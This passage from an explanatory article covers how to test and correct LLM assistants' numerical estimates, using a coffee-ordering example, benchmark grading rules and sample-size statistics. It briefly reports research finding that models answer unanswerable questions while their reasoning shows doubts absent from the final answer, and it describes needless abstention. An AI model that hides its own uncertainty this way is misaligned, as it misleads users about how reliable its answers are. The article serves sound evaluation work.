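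Adding the same amount to every range treats easy and hard questions alike. Hobor and colleagues instead scaled the correction to the width of each range. They divided each past error by the width of the model's range, found the quantile Q of these ratios, and used

new range = estimate ± Q × original width

This brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model and subject, up from 9% to 44%.

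The correction can make an assistant's ranges reflect how little it knows, but it doesn't add knowledge, and the corrected ranges may be too wide to be useful. Q was typically between 2 and 5, which the researchers describe as making the ranges two to five times as wide. But the formula extends the range by Q times the original width on each side of the estimate, so the new range is four to ten times as wide. With Q = 2 and an estimate of 360 cups, a range of 230 to 550 becomes −280 to 1,000. On the log scale it would be about 60 to 2,100, which is little better than an organiser's own guess.

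The method also needs at least 19 past questions for a 95% range, because with fewer, the formula gives a position higher than the number of results. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 for each model and subject, which is too few for the guarantee. They had about 30 for most combinations. With 30, the formula picks the largest result, so a single bad miss can determine the width of every range.

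The guarantee is an average over questions like those the developer collected. If half of those questions are about news and half about obscure statistics, the adjusted ranges could contain the true value 99% of the time for news and 81% for statistics, which still averages 90%. An organiser asking about coffee wouldn't know which figure applied to her question. *LLMs are Overconfident* states that the guarantee still holds when the kind of question changes, but this contradicts the condition in its proof. Someone who adjusted an assistant's ranges using Science Olympiad questions would have no guarantee for questions about catering, and would need to redo the adjustment whenever the model changed.

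A widened range no longer follows from the assumptions in the reply. An organiser who multiplied the factors herself would get 230 to 550 cups and wonder where 180 to 690 came from. The assistant should explain the difference: "These assumptions give 230 to 550 cups. My ranges for similar questions have been too narrow, so I'd plan for 180 to 690."

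## Testing whether an assistant estimates when it should

Wider ranges don't help the organiser if the assistant replies "I don't know" when she asks about the coffee. An assistant can give excellent ranges when asked for them but never offer one unprompted, or it can offer ranges all the time and get most of them wrong. A developer therefore needs one test of whether the assistant chooses the right kind of reply and another of whether its estimates are good.

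### Three groups of questions

To test the choice of reply, a developer needs questions of three kinds:

- **Known:** "How many people have registered?", with the registration list attached. The right reply is a plain answer.
- **Estimable:** "How many cups of coffee will they drink?" The right reply is a reasoned estimate.
- **Out of reach:** "What was the number on last year's catering invoice?" The right reply is an abstention, preferably with advice on where to look.

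All three examples are requests for a number about the same event, so the assistant can't choose its reply by topic. The tester shouldn't ask for a range or mention that "I don't know" is acceptable, because either would reveal the kind of reply wanted.

| Right reply | Gave a plain answer | Gave a reasoned estimate | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | Right choice | Needless vagueness | Withheld fact |
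| Reasoned estimate | False precision | Right choice | Withheld estimate |
| Abstention | Fabrication | Estimate without a basis | Right choice |

An assistant can choose the right kind of reply and still give a wrong number. If it says that 310 people have registered when the list shows 300, it was right to give a plain answer but misread the list.

Needless vagueness usually means the assistant skipped a step it could have taken. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. "Between one and three" would have included the correct answer, 1, but it would have been needlessly vague because the model could have counted the letters.

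An assistant may fabricate an answer because it doesn't realise that it can't answer a question, or it may realise this and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal sense of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. *AbstentionBench* similarly found doubts in models' written reasoning that were missing from their final answers. A tester who can read the reasoning should look for such doubts, because an assistant that has them needs different training from one that doesn't.

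The tester should report results for each group separately, because the overall percentage of right choices shows little about how an assistant goes wrong. If the groups are equally large, an assistant that always abstains and one that always estimates both choose correctly a third of the time.

Some questions fit none of the rows because they leave out information needed to answer them. In an example from *AbstentionBench*, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The assistant should ask for the weight, so these questions need a fourth group.

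The groups also depend on what the assistant knows. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked models the same questions 100 times each and found that the answers a model gave more consistently were more often correct. A tester could ask each question ten times and count the fact as known if the model gets it right at least nine times.

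A test should treat a question as estimable if a competent person with the same tools as the model could give a narrower range than the asker's own. This shouldn't depend on how well the tested model does, because the test would then exclude the model's worst estimates.

To test the quality of the estimates, the tester then asks for a 90% range on every estimable question, so that the assistant can't raise its coverage by skipping the hard ones. Each question goes in a new conversation.

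### How existing tests would grade a range

Four existing tests cover parts of this question. SimpleQA (Wei and colleagues) is a factual test, and *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a harder one that penalises errors. *AbstentionBench* tests whether models decline unanswerable questions, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tests whether OpenAI's models follow the company's Model Spec.

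None of them has a grade for a range. The table shows how their grading instructions would probably apply to the answer "about 360 cups, with a 90% chance of 230 to 550" if people actually drank 420.

| Test | Probable grade | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Not attempted | Same as "I don't know" |
| AA-Omniscience | Partially correct or not attempted | Same as "I don't know" |
| AbstentionBench | Abstention | Good if the question is labelled unanswerable, otherwise bad |
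| Model Spec Evals | Depends on the instructions for that question | Good if they call for an estimate |

SimpleQA includes only questions with a single, indisputable answer that won't change, so the coffee question could not appear in it. Under its grading rules, if a paper has 120,000 citations, "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" and "more than 50k" count as not attempted. Adding "around" thus removes the penalty for an error without adding information.

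*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts the SimpleQA test to 1,000 questions and gives the numerical ones explicit tolerances. Counts up to 50 must usually be exact, medium-sized quantities can be off by about 1%, and those above 10,000 by about 5%. For example, the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 was 8,282, and any figure from 8,199 to 8,365 counts as correct. This grades near misses more fairly, but an assistant still gets no credit for stating how far off it might be, and an answer like "around 100k" is still graded as not attempted.

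AA-Omniscience tells models to give just the answer, with no explanation, so they can't state their assumptions. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu (a unit of heat) per short ton. "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. The overall score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so a partially correct answer adds nothing, the same as an abstention.

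Models have become much better at this test. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46 on a harder version from October 2026. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, and its score implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, so its score implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and abstained or answered partially on the other 37%.

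Gemini 4 Carbon therefore leads by making fewer errors, even though it gives fewer correct answers. That is progress in choosing between a plain answer and an abstention. But the score doesn't measure how often a good estimate could have been useful in those 37%.

*AbstentionBench* uses a language model as a judge. Under its instructions, explicit uncertainty is a sign of abstention, and when the correct answer changes over time, an approximate answer with a disclaimer counts as an abstention. The judge must also ignore accuracy, so hedged estimates of 360 and 36,000 cups would get the same grade.

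Model Spec Evals would be the easiest to adapt, because each of its 596 prompts comes with a short description of a compliant reply, and that description could require a range and the main assumption behind it. But the prompts cover 225 parts of the Spec, fewer than three each on average, so the results are a very weak measure of compliance with any one part. GPT-5.4 Thinking's overall compliance rate of 87% is therefore no evidence that it estimates when it should. The evaluation also lacks the true values needed to check how often an assistant's ranges contain the right answer.

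### Graders that mistake hedging for estimating

A grader that looks for expressions of doubt will confuse hedged answers with estimates. It will count "360 cups, but it could be higher or lower" as an estimate, though it gives no usable range, and miss "Between 230 and 550 cups, assuming two per coffee drinker," which is an estimate without hedging words.

The *AbstentionBench* judge, a small Llama model, agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. If it misjudges abstentions and answers at the same rate, a model that abstains on 90% of unanswerable questions will appear to abstain on about 80%, and one that abstains on 10% will appear to abstain on about 20%. The judge is also given whether the model should have abstained, which could bias its verdict.

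To find replies that were hard to grade, Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA grader mark each reply ten times. The grades often varied for approximate numbers and soft refusals. For example, one model answered that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify three stars a minute, or 180 an hour, when the reference answer was 200 an hour.

It is safer to give the grader a smaller job. It can copy out the central value, the two bounds, the stated level and any assumptions, and leave a field blank if the reply doesn't include it. Fixed rules can then classify the reply:

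- A single figure without a range or assumptions is a plain answer, even if it begins with "around", because readers treat it as one.
- An approximate value or range with at least one assumption is a reasoned estimate.
- A reply without any value is an abstention.
- A range without assumptions gets its own category, since the asker can use it but can't check it.

A program can score the range, so the grader never has to judge its quality. Guo and Wolfe checked their grading instructions against invented replies that people had labelled as compliant or not. The same method would work here, especially with pairs of replies that differ only in their hedging.

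### Whether the assumptions produce the number

An assistant can state plausible assumptions that it didn't use to make its estimate. To check whether it used them, the tester changes one part of the question and sees whether the answer changes as it should. The table assumes the original answer was 360 cups, with a 90% range of 230 to 550 and about 2.1 cups per coffee drinker.

| Change to the question | Expected answer |
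|---|---|
| Each coffee drinker has three cups | About 510 cups |
| 600 people have registered, not 300 | About 720 cups |
| The same question in other words | About 360 cups |
| The total in litres, with 200 ml cups | About 72 litres |
| An 80% range | About 255 to 505 cups |
| A 95% range | About 215 to 600 cups |

The tester should ask each version in a new conversation. In the same conversation, the assistant could multiply its earlier answer by 3/2.1, which would show that it can do arithmetic but not that the first number came from the assumption. Answers also vary by chance, so the tester should ask each version several times and compare the medians.

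For a factor that multiplies the total, the size of the response is

response = ln(new estimate / old estimate) / ln(new input / old input)

A response of 1 means the estimate moved in proportion to the input. If the assistant raises its estimate only to 400 cups when told to assume three per drinker, the response is about 0.3, so the stated calculation probably didn't produce the number. A response a little above 1 can be reasonable, because a crowd that drinks more coffee per drinker may also have more drinkers. The tester should also change an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the cups, and check that the estimate stays the same.

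If a question is reworded without changing its meaning, the assistant should give the same number and the same kind of reply. "How many cups should I order?" is a different question, because a good answer includes a safety margin. If one wording gets an estimate and another with the same meaning gets "I don't know", the assistant is reacting to the phrasing.

For the question in litres, the tester has to state the size of the cup. Otherwise, a different answer may only mean that the assistant assumed a different cup size. An answer of 7.2 or 720 litres would point to a conversion error.

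If the assistant's uncertainty is roughly normal on the log scale, its 95% range should be about 1.5 times as wide as its 80% range on that scale. If the two ranges are nearly identical over many questions, at least one of them contains the true value too often or too rarely.

An assistant can pass all these checks and still be wrong. If it assumes 20 cups per drinker, its answers may adjust correctly to every change and still be about ten times too high. Testing accuracy requires comparing the estimates with true values, because these checks only test whether an asker can correct an estimate.

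### How many questions a test needs

Measured coverage varies by chance. If the true coverage is p and the test has n independent questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If an assistant gives 90% ranges for 200 questions, the standard error of the share that contain the true answer is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2 percentage points. For a perfectly calibrated assistant, that share would usually be between 86% and 94%.

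Coverage of 79% is more than five standard errors too low. A calibrated assistant would do that badly less than once in 100,000 tests, so this is clearly a shortfall. Coverage of 87% is only 1.4 standard errors too low, and a calibrated assistant would score that or less about one time in ten. A tester would need about 850 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true coverage of 87% at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 70 to detect a true coverage of 79%.

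These figures assume that a miss on one question says nothing about the next. Suppose the 200 questions come from 20 conferences, with ten questions about each. If the assistant overestimates attendance at one of them, its ranges for coffee, tea and lunches may all miss together. With m questions per conference and a correlation of r between their results, the test is worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

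independent questions. If r is 0.3, that is 54, and the standard error doubles to about 4 points. It is therefore better to ask one question about each of many events. Asking the same questions in several wordings is useful for checking consistency, but doesn't add independent evidence about coverage.

When two assistants give ranges for the same questions, the comparison depends only on the questions where one range contains the true answer and the other doesn't. If only the first assistant's range contains the answer on 20 of 200 questions, and only the second's on 12, the first leads by 4 percentage points. The standard error is about 2.8 points, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

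### Memorised answers and faulty references

If an assistant has seen the true total for a conference, it may correctly reply "420 cups". The three-group test would count this as false precision, although the assistant was recalling a fact. Memorised answers can also make its ranges look narrower and more reliable than they would be on new questions.

One safeguard is to keep most questions private. Jackson and colleagues published only 10% of theirs. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private questions of the newer version, the average difference was only 0.2 points. This gives little sign that models generally benefited from seeing the public questions, though a single model could have benefited without changing the average much. For estimates, the tester can add a similar question about an event whose total was never published. If the assistant gives the exact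 figure for the published total but is only roughly right about the unpublished one, the question about the published total belongs in the known group for that assistant.

Faulty reference values make good ranges look bad. Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 randomly chosen SimpleQA questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. In 28 of those cases, there was a problem with the question or its reference answer. In the rest, the grader or the person answering had made a mistake. The researchers estimated that about 3% of the test was faulty.

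If 3% of the reference answers in a test of ranges are wrong and the ranges miss all of them, perfectly calibrated 90% ranges will have measured coverage of about 87%. Adding questions makes this result more misleading because the standard error shrinks. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is only 0.7 points, so 87% would look like clear evidence of overconfidence.

Sentinel asks reviewers of its Fermi test to choose one of four explanations for each low-scoring answer: the model was wrong, the reference was wrong, the question was ambiguous, or the approach was sound but the result was off because of, say, a unit mismatch. These categories are useful because each calls for a different correction. But reviewing only low scores biases the result in the model's favour, since reviewers will remove faulty references that hurt it and keep those that happened to help. Reviewers should instead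 check a random sample of all questions, without seeing the model's answers.
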